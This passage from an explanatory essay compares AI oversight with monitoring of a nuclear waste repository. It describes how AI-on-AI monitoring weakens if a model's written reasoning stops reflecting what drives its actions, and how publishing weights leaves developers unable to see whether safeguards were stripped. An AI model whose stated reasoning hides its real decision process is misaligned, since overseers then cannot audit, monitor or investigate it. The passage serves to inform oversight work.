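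Monitoring may also become less informative. Companies commonly use one AI model to check another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. All three become harder if the written reasoning stops reflecting what determines a model's actions. The failing sensors in FISST are a milder problem because engineers can still take cores from the clay.

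A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of these advantages. SKB could lift its test copper out of the rock and examine it, but nobody can collect every copy of a set of weights. Publication does let researchers study and test the model without the company's permission, which no one outside Posiva can do with FISST. But the developer lacks evidence of who runs the model, what they have changed, and whether they have removed the safeguards. A developer that plans to publish has to gather evidence about use while the model still runs on its own servers, a period that lasted 12 days for Stable Diffusion.
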